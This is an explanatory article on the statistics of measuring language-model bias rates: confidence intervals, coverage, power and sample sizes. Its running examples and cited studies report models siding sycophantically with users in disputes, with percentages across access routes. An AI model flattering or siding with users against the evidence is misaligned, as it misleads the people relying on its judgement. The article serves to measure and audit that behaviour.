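# Estimating bias rates of language models: sample size, confidence intervals and item-level predictors

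## What a bias rate is and what a test set can say about it

A bias rate is the share of a language model's answers that err in one specified direction. For example, the model might side with whoever asks the question, or refuse a request about one group of people while granting the same request about another. To estimate the rate, an auditor assembles a test set of items, each a question or scenario with a rule for scoring the answer. The model answers each item, a grader (a person or another model) decides whether the answer shows the bias, and the auditor divides the number of biased answers by the number of items. How much the auditor can conclude from this percentage depends on what else could have produced the same count, and on whether the conclusion covers only these items or also others like them.

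Suppose an auditor collects 200 disputes, each between two people. In each dispute, one person describes the facts to the model and asks who is right, and the evidence is against the person asking. An answer scores 1 if it sides with the asker and 0 if it does not. The model sides with the asker in 24 disputes, so the estimated bias rate is 24/200, or 12%.

Researchers run similar audits on real models. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested eight models, most now superseded, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge who was at fault. They chose posts whose top comment blamed the poster. The models cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average, with a range from 18% to 65%. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used newer models and a stricter test. They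 presented 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each side, and counted those in which the model found the person asking blameless both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 82.3% of conflicts through its programming interface, which developers use, and in 43.0% through the consumer chat site. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on the chat site than through the programming interface. A bias rate therefore describes a model as accessed through a particular route.

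### Random and systematic error

Suppose two models, A and B, each judge 100 disputes. The evidence supports the asker in 50 of them and goes against the asker in the other 50. Each model gets 12 wrong. Model A errs six times in the asker's favour and six times against, and it gets a different 12 wrong if the auditor repeats the test. Model B's 12 errors all favour the asker, and it makes mostly the same errors when the test is repeated.

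Both models are 88% accurate. Model A's errors are random. Over many disputes they favour neither side, and a majority vote over several answers to each dispute would remove most of them. Model B's error is systematic, meaning it recurs in the same direction across repeats (independent answers by the same model to the same item) or across items of one kind, so it does not average out.

The invented audit of 200 disputes cannot by itself tell these two kinds of model apart. Since the evidence is always against the asker, any wrong verdict favours the asker. Model A, which has no lean, errs on six of the 50 disputes of that type, which is also 12%. To show that a model favours askers, the auditor needs disputes in which a careless model would err against the asker. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about a 2020 paper on measuring fairness makes the same point with the sentence "The doctor gave instructions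 to the nurse before she left." A program that takes "she" to mean the nurse may be following a stereotype, but it may also make the opposite mistake just as often with "he".

Repeating a question shows whether a result recurs. Klem and Peters put each conflict to the chat sites three times, and in 91.4% of cases a model received the same classification all three times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually drew at least 30 answers per question and split the error into bias, which comes from the model's central tendency being wrong, and variance, which comes from scatter around that tendency. In the models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4, variance's share of the error grew as the models reasoned for longer.

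That split does not quite fit the purpose of a bias audit. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that when each sample records only the chosen answer and the most common answer is correct, the method counts all of the question's error as variance. Suppose a model wrongly sides with the asker in three answers out of ten on every dispute where the evidence is against the asker. Its most common verdict is right each time, so the measure would show no bias, although every error favours the asker. An audit therefore has to treat errors that recur across items as bias, as well as errors that recur across repeats of the same item.

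### Three quantities that share a name

People use "bias rate" for at least three quantities, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

The most common bias rate is a proportion, the number of biased answers divided by the number of scored answers. It estimates how often a user in this position will encounter the error. The 12% in the invented audit is a proportion, and so are the scores on the usual tests of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user. In one of its several sycophancy tests, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) excludes responses that reach no clear conclusion. Such choices change the rate. If the model had declined to take a side in 20 of the 200 invented answers, the rate would be 24/200 = 12% with those answers included and 24/180 = 13.3% with them excluded.

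To find out whether some feature of an item changes how the model treats it, the auditor computes the error rate under each of two versions, or for each of two groups, and takes the difference. The Stanford AI Lab post defines bias this way, as the expected cost of errors to one group minus the expected cost to the other. With a cost of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the difference between the two error rates. For the invented models above, let the two groups be disputes where the evidence is against the asker and disputes where it favors the asker. Model A has an error rate of 12% in both groups, so the difference is zero. Model B has error rates of 24% in the first group and 0% in the second, a difference of 24 points.

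Bias is measured most cleanly by comparing versions of a test item that share the same facts. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) used 60 disputes, each with one set of objective facts and an account from each party. Each dispute appeared in four formats, which varied who was labelled "me" and whose account came first. A model that judged on content alone would support a position equally strongly whether it belonged to "me" or to "them". Any gap is the effect of the label, and a hard or badly written dispute affects both versions alike.

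The remaining quantity is the direction in which answers change. To measure it, the auditor sets aside every item on which the model gives the same verdict in both versions, or before and after the user objects, and checks which way the others moved. SycEval, a test in which a simulated user disputes the model's answer, classifies changes from wrong to right as "progressive" and changes from right to wrong as "regressive". According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), SycEval's overall sycophancy rate was near 58%, and progressive changes made up most of it. A reader who saw only the 58% would probably assume that the model had mostly abandoned correct answers.

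Direction has the opposite weakness: it carries no information about frequency. If a model changed its verdict on two disputes in a thousand, both times toward the asker, then all of its changes would favour the asker and hardly any user would notice. (The formula for this quantity belongs with the analysis of matched versions.)

Some published rates mix these ideas. Klem and Peters report the share of conflicts in which the model absolves both sides, which is a proportion of pairs of verdicts. The two verdicts in such a pair contradict each other, an inconsistency that a single telling of the conflict cannot reveal. But a model that tossed a coin for every verdict would absolve both sides in a quarter of conflicts and blame both sides in another quarter. A model shows evidence of leaning toward the asker if it absolves both sides more often than it blames both.

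### These items, or items like them

The 24 verdicts in the invented audit can be used to estimate either the bias rate on these 200 disputes or the rate over the wider population of similar disputes, of which these 200 are a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for accuracy. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on all potential questions of the same sort. The estimate is 12% for both rates, but the uncertainty around it differs.

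The rate on a fixed set is uncertain even when the auditor has tested every item, because a model can answer the same item differently another time. The fixed-set rate is the average, over the 200 disputes, of the model's probability of siding with the asker, and one answer per dispute gives only a rough estimate of those probabilities.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the case for the fixed target. It fits when the benchmark is itself of interest, as with a published test whose score people quote, a comparison of two models on the same items, or an audit of a complete item bank. A repeat of such an evaluation would use the same items, so differences in their difficulty add no sampling noise. The fixed target also requires no assumption about where the items came from.

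Most claims about bias, though, are about the wider population. People usually want to know how a model treats anyone who is in the wrong, not just the people in the 200 disputes an auditor collected. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks evaluators to treat their questions as draws from an unseen "super-population". Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, allows few exceptions, such as a driving test whose questions are all public, where the whole task is to know those questions. Choosing between the fixed questions and the wider population can change a conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, notes that on a set of difficult science questions, two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe of questions.

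A bias rate is hard to estimate for a wider population of items because benchmark items are rarely a random sample. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, including 7.0% that used only random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested models on the most recent public problems from a coding site. They call it an idealisation to apply their results to a wider population of problems, because they took every problem from one window of time without sampling.

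A larger test set does not remove the error caused by unrepresentative selection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show this with a dataset of conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, then analysed the samples as if they were random. As the samples grew, the error in estimated satisfaction persisted and the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The intervals contained the true value far less often than the nominal 95%.

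An auditor can define the population by listing every eligible case, such as all the disputes that users brought to a service in one month, and sampling from the list so that each case has a known chance of selection. "Similar disputes" then means the disputes on the list, and the confidence interval is for the bias rate among them. Without such a list, an auditor can still calculate an interval for the wider population, but its width is best read as the minimum uncertainty, because it accounts for chance variation in which items were drawn but not for a selection method that favored some kinds of items.

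### Data noise and prediction noise

The two targets call for different parts of the same variance. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average, and for a score on a randomly drawn item it splits exactly in two:

Var(score) = Var(E[score | item]) + E[Var(score | item)]

E[score | item] is the model's average score on one item over infinitely many repeats. If a biased answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, this average is the probability *p* of a biased answer on that item. The first term on the right is then the variance of *p* across items. Wang calls this data noise, the uncertainty from having drawn these items and not others. The second term is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). This is prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same item across repeats.

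Only prediction noise affects an estimate for the fixed target, and an auditor can shrink it as far as the budget allows by collecting more repeats. Data noise also affects an estimate for the wider population. Repeats still reduce prediction noise in that case, but only more items can reduce the contribution of data noise.

Three hypothetical models show how much the distinction can matter. Each has a true bias rate of 12%, so its total variance is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The table gives the standard error for 200 unrelated items with one answer each. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and its target if the study were repeated many times, and it equals √(relevant variance / number of items).

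| How the 12% arises | Data noise (variance) | Prediction noise (variance) | Standard error, these items | Standard error, wider population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item has a 12% chance of the biased answer | 0 | 0.1056 | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| One item in five has a 60% chance, the rest none | 0.0576 | 0.0480 | 1.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 12% of items always draw the biased answer, the rest never | 0.1056 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 points |

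Collecting ten answers per item would reduce the standard errors in the middle row to 0.5 points for these items and 1.8 points for the wider population. It would not change the standard errors in the last row.

With only one answer per item, an auditor can't tell which row applies. One answer is enough for the wider population, where the standard error is the same in all three rows, but the tighter interval for the fixed items requires at least two answers to each. Treating repeated answers as separate items is not appropriate for either target. Zhou and colleagues had five runs on each of 99 problems, and an interval that treated them as 495 independent results was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

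### Intervals, coverage and power

The invented audit's estimate of the rate in the wider population has a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 2.3 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval, which Miller recommends for large test sets, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 7.5% to 16.5%. Other formulas work better when there are few items or the rate is near zero, but the intervals they give are interpreted the same way.

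The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. If many auditors each drew a fresh sample of disputes and computed an interval in a valid way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. This share is the method's coverage. It is not the probability that the true rate lies between 7.5% and 16.5%, although the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty in this way. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that this particular interval either contains the true rate or does not, and that a probability for the rate itself would need further assumptions about which rates were plausible beforehand. The 95% is also not the chance that the next audit's estimate will fall inside this interval.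 Under ideal conditions, that chance is about 83% for a second study of the same size, because the second estimate has noise of its own.

Statistical power is the probability that a planned study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the auditor decides in advance to report a bias rate above 10% only if at least 29 of 200 answers side with the asker. A true rate of exactly 10% would produce a count that high less than 3% of the time. If the true rate is 20%, the audit will reach 29 about 98% of the time. If it is 12%, the audit will reach 29 only about 16% of the time, so the auditor will usually miss a rate that is above 10%. A count of 24 would fall short of 29, but with power that low, this is hardly evidence that the rate is 10% or less.

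## Choosing a confidence interval for a single rate

The interval of 7.5% to 16.5% around the invented audit's 12% comes from the textbook formula, known as the Wald interval. This formula is adequate for 24 biased answers in 200, but it can be badly wrong when biased answers are rare, as they are when an auditor tests a model with little bias. The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys intervals are much more reliable in that case, and they too need only the number of biased answers and the total. All four methods assume one answer per item and unrelated items, so their intervals are too narrow for a test set with several variants of one story.

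### The Wald interval and its failures

Suppose *x* of *n* items draw a biased answer, so that the estimate is p̂ = *x*/*n*, and let *p* be the true rate. Over many audits p̂ averages *p*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). By the central limit theorem, the distribution of an average approaches the bell-shaped normal curve as *n* grows, so in about 95% of large audits p̂ lands within *z* = 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The auditor does not know *p*, so the Wald method puts p̂ in its place inside the standard error:

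p̂ ± *z* √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*)

That substitution causes much of the problem. If an audit catches too few biased answers, p̂ and the estimated standard error are both too low, which makes the interval narrower and more likely to miss the true rate.

When a model gives no biased answers, the standard error is zero and the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%. When it gives one, two or three biased answers among 14 or more items, the lower limit is negative. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both problems on a real test of tool use with 20 questions. For some of the older models it plots, the Wald interval has no width, and for others the interval extends below 0% or above 100%.

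These odd-looking intervals reflect poor coverage. Suppose the true bias rate is 2% and an auditor tests 50 items. The chance of seeing no biased answers is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, and in that case the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate in only about 64% of such audits.

Coverage improves with more items, but not steadily. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed exact coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. It climbs to 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because counts are whole numbers. An audit that finds one biased answer gives an upper limit just above 0.5% at 591 items but just below it at 592, where the interval therefore excludes the true rate. Smaller jumps occur at less extreme rates. With 100 items, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%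 and 91.1% if it is 10.7%.

Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of errors and non-errors are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues found this inadequate because, even in very large samples, coverage can fall to 87.5% with a minimum of 5 and to 92.6% with a minimum of 10. An auditor also cannot check whether the rule is met, because the expected numbers depend on the unknown rate.

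### The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys intervals

The **Wilson interval** keeps the normal approximation but drops the substitution. It contains every candidate rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, where each candidate supplies its own standard error:

|p̂ − *p*| ≤ *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two solutions are the limits:

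(*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*n*p̂(1 − p̂) + *z*²/4)

Since *z*² is about 3.84, the centre of the interval is the rate the auditor would get after adding nearly four imaginary answers, half of them biased. This moves the centre toward 50% and keeps the interval from collapsing to zero width. As a shortcut, the auditor can add two biased and two unbiased answers to the data and then apply the Wald formula, which gives the Agresti-Coull interval.

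The **Clopper-Pearson interval** avoids the normal curve altogether and works from the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each count when items are independent. The lower limit is the rate at which a count of *x* or more would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which a count of *x* or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. Software finds both from the beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers between 0 and 1. If B(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the point below which a share *q* of the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution lies, the limits are:

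B(0.025; *x*, *n* − *x* + 1) and B(0.975; *x* + 1, *n* − *x*)

The lower limit is 0 when *x* = 0, and the upper limit is 1 when *x* = *n*. Statisticians call this interval exact because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate. Coverage is usually above 95% because *x* can only be a whole number, so the chance that the true rate falls outside a given limit is rarely exactly 2.5%.

The **Jeffreys interval** comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a distribution describing which rates are plausible before the audit, and updates it with the data. The Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), a standard choice for someone with little prior information. After *x* biased answers in *n*, the updated distribution is Beta(*x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½), and the interval takes its middle 95%:

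B(0.025; *x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½) and B(0.975; *x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½)

Brown and colleagues set the lower limit to 0 when there are no biased answers. Another common choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally plausible and replaces each ½ in the formula with 1.

### Two worked examples

For the invented audit, *x* = 24, *n* = 200 and p̂ = 0.12. The centre of the Wilson interval is (24 + 1.92)/(200 + 3.84) = 0.1272. Its half-width is 1.96/203.84 × √(21.12 + 0.96) = 0.0452, so the interval runs from 8.2% to 17.2%. These limits satisfy the interval's definition. If the true rate were 17.2%, the standard error would be 2.7 points, and 12% would lie 1.96 standard errors below it. If the true rate were 8.2%, the standard error would be 1.9 points, and 12% would lie 1.96 standard errors above it. Because the standard error is larger at the upper limit, the Wilson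 interval extends further above the estimate than below it, unlike the symmetric Wald interval.

In a smaller invented audit, 1 of 50 answers sides with the asker. The Wald standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/50) = 0.0198, so the Wald interval is −1.9% to 5.9%. The Wilson centre is 2.92/53.84 = 0.0542 and the half-width is 1.96/53.84 × √(0.98 + 0.96) = 0.0507, so the Wilson interval is 0.4% to 10.5%.

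| Interval | 24 of 200 | 1 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 7.5% to 16.5% | −1.9% to 5.9% |
| Wilson | 8.2% to 17.2% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7.8% to 17.3% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| Jeffreys | 8.0% to 17.0% | 0.2% to 9.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 8.2% to 17.2% | 0.5% to 10.4% |

In the larger audit, the choice of method changes each limit by less than a percentage point. In the smaller one, the Wald interval would rule out a bias rate of 8%, but no other method in the table would. The shortcut of adding two answers of each kind gives 8.2% to 17.3% for 24 of 200, but its lower limit for 1 of 50 is −0.6%, so it can still give an impossible limit when counts are low.

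### Coverage in simulated evaluations

Two recent studies tested these intervals under conditions typical of language-model evaluation. Both included the percentile bootstrap, which many evaluation tools offer. This method draws *n* items at random from the test set, with replacement, and recomputes the rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For a single rate, it has the same weakness as the Wald interval. If the data contain no biased answers, no resample can contain one, so the interval has zero width. For 1 biased answer in 50, the interval is 0% to 6%.

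Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions) and computed intervals at 100 nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%. In the small data sets, the Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate much less often than the nominal level. The coverage of Wilson intervals and of Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to the nominal level at every size. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

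The simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian prior assumes. This favoured the Bayesian interval, which automatically has the right average coverage when the two distributions match. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small data sets, but the problem shrank fairly quickly as the data sets grew.

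Drawing true rates uniformly also produces few low ones, since only one draw in twenty falls below 5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) put more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. Its simulation for yes/no data used 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within 10 points of 0% or 100%, and 2,000 simulated data sets for each combination of rate and sample size. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over the 12 rates, and the lowest coverage in any one combination.

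| Interval | 15 items | 50 items | Lowest in any combination | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 87.5% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 87.8% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 94.7% | 89.0% | 20.2 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

At 100 items, the Wald and bootstrap intervals still had only about 91% coverage, compared with about 95% for Wilson and Jeffreys. The very low figures in the third column are expected at a true rate of 2% or 98%. At a true rate of 2%, 74% of 15-item audits contain no biased answer, and in those audits the Wald and bootstrap intervals have zero width.

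Arawjo also drew small random subsets from real models' results on large benchmarks, treating the score on the full benchmark as the true score. The Wald interval did better here than on the synthetic data, with 84.9% coverage at 15 items and 94.9% at 100. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed at about 96% throughout. Intervals were wider on the real data than on the synthetic data, which suggests that the real scores were less extreme. If so, the synthetic results are more relevant to audits of rare biases, and the real-data results to audits of common ones.

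Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The bootstrap avoids assumptions about the shape of the data, but this is no advantage here because yes/no answers to independent items have a known distribution. Mitra's evaluation software, described in *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026), similarly uses Wilson intervals for proportions and offers bootstrap methods for more complicated scores.

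### Frequentist and Bayesian intervals

Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are frequentist, so their 95% refers to coverage. A 95% Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior and the data. Bayesian analysis also gives the probability that the rate lies in any other range. For example, with a uniform prior, the 24 biased answers in the invented audit leave about a 15% probability that the true rate is below 10%.

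The sources disagree less about how well the intervals perform than about whether an evaluator should make a Bayesian or a frequentist statement. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate, but lean Bayesian overall because Bayesian methods extend more easily to complicated designs. Brown and colleagues consider Wilson and Jeffreys so similar for 40 items or fewer that the choice is a matter of taste. Above 40, they recommend Agresti-Coull, mainly because it is simple. In Arawjo's simulations, Jeffreys scored marginally better than Wilson on a measure that combines width with a penalty for missing the true rate. Arawjo still chose Wilson, to keep the software's methods frequentist.

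With 24 biased answers out of 200, the choice of prior makes little difference because the intervals nearly coincide. It starts to matter at low counts. The uniform prior is equivalent to adding two answers to the data, one of them biased, and the Jeffreys prior is equivalent to adding one answer counted as half biased. For 1 of 50, an observed rate of 2%, the average of the updated distribution is 2/52 = 3.8% with the uniform prior and 1.5/51 = 2.9% with the Jeffreys prior.

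In very small audits, this pull can move the whole interval past the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the auditor tests 10 items. If one answer is biased, the uniform-prior interval starts at 2.3%, so it covers the true rate only when no answers are biased, which happens 82% of the time. The Wilson interval for 1 of 10 starts at 1.8% and still covers the true rate. The lowest coverage for a Bayesian interval in Arawjo's simulations was about the same, at 81.0%.

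An informative prior shifts the interval more. Suppose earlier audits of similar models found rates near 10%, and the auditor gives them the weight of 100 answers by using a Beta(10, 90) prior. After 1 biased answer in 50, the interval is roughly 3.7% to 12%, which excludes the observed 2%. This shift is sensible if the new model resembles the old ones and the sample happened to contain few biased answers, but it hides the improvement if the developer has fixed the problem. An auditor who uses an informative prior should therefore publish it and also report the interval under the Jeffreys prior.

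### Claims that must not understate the risk

Many statisticians consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too conservative. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and accept it only where coverage must never fall below the nominal level. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, found that it is on average wider than a Jeffreys, Wilson or Agresti-Coull interval by about 1/*n*, almost regardless of the true rate. The difference is about half a percentage point with 200 items and two points with 50.

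Statisticians disagree about whether "95%" should mean average coverage over all possible rates or the minimum at any rate. The minimum matters for bias audits because developers often hope to show a rate near zero, and the coverage of approximate intervals is usually worst near 0% or 100%. Defenders of these intervals prefer the average because, they argue, few people need an estimate at those extremes, but that argument is weak for bias audits. Thulin found that with 250 items and true rates from 1% to 99%, coverage fell as low as about 93% for Wilson and 88% for Jeffreys. Even at 2,000 items, neither had a minimum above 94%.

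Brown and colleagues trace the Wilson interval's worst dips in coverage to its lower limit. One biased answer in a large test set gives a lower limit of about 0.18/*n*. If the true rate is just below that, the interval misses it whenever there is any biased answer, and coverage is about 84%. They suggest replacing the lower limit with 0.051/*n* for one biased answer and 0.355/*n* for two. For 1 biased answer in 50, this lowers the limit from 0.4% to 0.1%.

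A safety claim usually concerns the upper end of the interval. A developer who wants to state that the bias rate is at most some figure needs a one-sided 95% upper bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the side of understating the rate. The Wilson bound is the upper limit calculated with *z* = 1.645. The Jeffreys and Clopper-Pearson bounds use the 0.95 quantile of the beta distribution instead of the 0.975 quantile. In the invented audit with 1 biased answer in 50, the bounds are 7.6% for Jeffreys, 8.5% for Wilson and 9.1% for Clopper-Pearson.

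The Jeffreys and Wilson upper bounds can fall below the true rate more often than their nominal confidence level implies. If the true rate were just above 7.6%, an audit of 50 items would find one biased answer or none about 10% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound would understate the rate in all those audits. The corresponding figure at a rate just above the Wilson bound is about 7%, and for Clopper-Pearson it is 5%, by construction. Good two-sided coverage can hide this problem, because too many misses on one side are offset by too few on the other. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that the Wilson method's coverage looks better for two-sided intervals than for one-sided ones, and Thulin left the one-sided Wilson bound out of the comparison because it performed very poorly.

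For a published claim that a rate is below some limit, the exact interval's coverage guarantee seems worth the slightly greater width. Thulin reports that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. The guarantee depends on the binomial model being correct, and it does not account for errors from unrepresentative items or a grader that misses biased answers.

### A rule of choice

An auditor should choose the interval before seeing the results, based on the number of items and the rate they expect from earlier tests or a pilot. If they pick whichever interval looks best afterwards, none of the intervals can be relied on to have its stated coverage.

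| Items | Expected rate between about 10% and 90% | Expected rate closer to 0% or 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 | Report the count, with a Clopper-Pearson interval if one is necessary | Same |
| 15 to a few hundred | Wilson, or Jeffreys for a Bayesian analysis | Wilson, or Clopper-Pearson if three or fewer biased answers are likely |
| A thousand or more | Wilson; Wald will be almost identical | Wilson, or Clopper-Pearson if three or fewer biased answers are likely |

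The cut-off of 15 follows Arawjo's software, which reports no statistics for smaller samples. In the bottom row, with 240 biased answers in 2,000, the Wald and Wilson limits differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but Wilson takes no more effort, so there is little reason to switch to Wald. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is safer for claiming that a bias rate is below a stated limit, whatever the number of items.

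## How many items a single rate needs

The invented audit found 24 biased answers out of 200, which gives a Wilson interval of 8.2% to 17.2%. Whether that is precise enough depends on what someone will do with the result. If a developer plans to retrain the model at any rate above 5%, the audit is precise enough, because the whole interval lies above 5%. If the developer's limit is 15%, the interval includes the limit, so the audit can't show whether the model exceeds it. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a model that must beat a threshold before further testing. An interval entirely above the threshold supports the decision, and an interval that crosses it leaves the decision open.

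An auditor can therefore use the decision to work out how narrow the interval must be. If the limit is 15% and the expected rate is near 12%, the interval should extend no more than about 3 points above the estimate.

### From width to number of items

The half-width of the Wald interval is *d* = *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

The auditor sets *p* to the expected rate, uses *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, and rounds *n* up. For a rate of 12% and a half-width of 3 points, *n* is 3.8415 × 0.1056/0.0009 = 450.7, so the audit needs 451 independent items.

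| Expected rate | ±1 point | ±3 points | ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 381 | 43 | 16 |
| 5% | 1,825 | 203 | 73 |
| 12% | 4,057 | 451 | 163 |
| 30% | 8,068 | 897 | 323 |
| 50% | 9,604 | 1,068 | 385 |

Halving the half-width of the confidence interval takes four times as many items. The number of items needed also rises as the rate approaches 50%, so an auditor who doesn't know the rate can plan for 50%. With 1,068 items, the margin will then be ±3 points or better. If the items come in related groups, the auditor needs to multiply these numbers of items by the design effect.

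The Wald interval is poor for reporting results, but it works for planning unless the error is rare. If 54 of the 451 answers are biased, the Wilson interval runs from 9.3% to 15.3%, which is also 3 percentage points either side of its centre.

An interval of the planned width can still land in the wrong place. If the true rate is 12%, the estimate will exceed 12% in about half of all audits, and an audit of 451 items has only about a 40% chance of producing a Wilson interval that lies wholly below 15%. To raise that chance to 80%, the auditor needs a power calculation, with *p*₀ as the limit and *p*₁ as the expected rate:

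*n* = (1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))²/(*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The value 0.84 is the point below which 80% of a standard normal distribution lies. For 15% and 12%, the formula gives about 1,050 items, more than twice the number that the width alone requires. The simpler formula is enough for an auditor who wants to describe a rate, but one who has to show that the rate is on the right side of a limit should use the second.

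### Rare errors and relative precision

At a rate of 1%, the 43 items in the table's top row give an interval of ±3 points, which is too wide to distinguish a model that never gives biased answers from one that gives them 4% of the time. An auditor usually wouldn't get even that interval, because about 65% of 43-item audits find no biased answers when the true rate is 1%.

McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated sample size and Wald interval coverage at several rates, keeping the half-width at 4 percentage points. At a rate of 10%, the sample-size formula gives about 220 items, and the interval has 93.8% coverage. Coverage falls to 21.4% at a rate of 1%, where the formula gives 24 items, and to 0.3% at a rate of 0.1%, where it gives three.

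Their alternative is to set the half-width as a fraction of the rate. If *r* = *d*/*p* is this relative margin, substituting *d* = *rp* into the formula gives

*n* = *z*²(1 − *p*)/(*r*²*p*)

| Expected rate | Within 50% of the rate | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 113 | 451 | 2,818 |
| 5% | 292 | 1,168 | 7,299 |
| 1% | 1,522 | 6,085 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 15,351 | 61,402 | 383,762 |

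For the invented audit's 12%, a margin of 25% is the same as 3 points, so the answer is again 451 items. Multiplying the formula by *p* gives the expected number of biased answers, *np* = *z*²(1 − *p*)/*r*², which hardly depends on the rate when *p* is small. The auditor needs about 15 biased answers for a margin of 50%, about 61 for 25% and about 384 for 10%. Estimating the rate of a rarer error therefore takes many more items, about twice as many if the error is half as common.

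McGrath and Burke recommend a relative margin between 10% and 50%. In their calculations, the Wald interval's coverage was between 92.5% and 93.3% at a margin of 50%. At a margin of 75%, it fell to about 90% for rates of 1% and below. The Wilson interval needs almost the same number of items as the Wald interval, but the Clopper-Pearson interval needs about 40% more at a margin of 40%.

### When no biased answer appears

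A relative margin is no help when the audit finds nothing, because the estimate is zero. The auditor can still put an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent items all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It holds because −ln(0.05) is 2.996, or about 3. The exact version is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for a count of zero. After 0 biased answers in 300 items, the exact upper limit is 0.99%, close to the rule's 1%. The one-sided Jeffreys bound is lower, at 0.64%, but it lacks the exact bound's coverage guarantee.

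Solving for *n* instead gives the number of clean items that a claim requires.

| Claim | Clean items needed |
|---|---|
| Rate below 5% | 59 |
| Rate below 1% | 299 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Rate below 0.01% | 29,956 |

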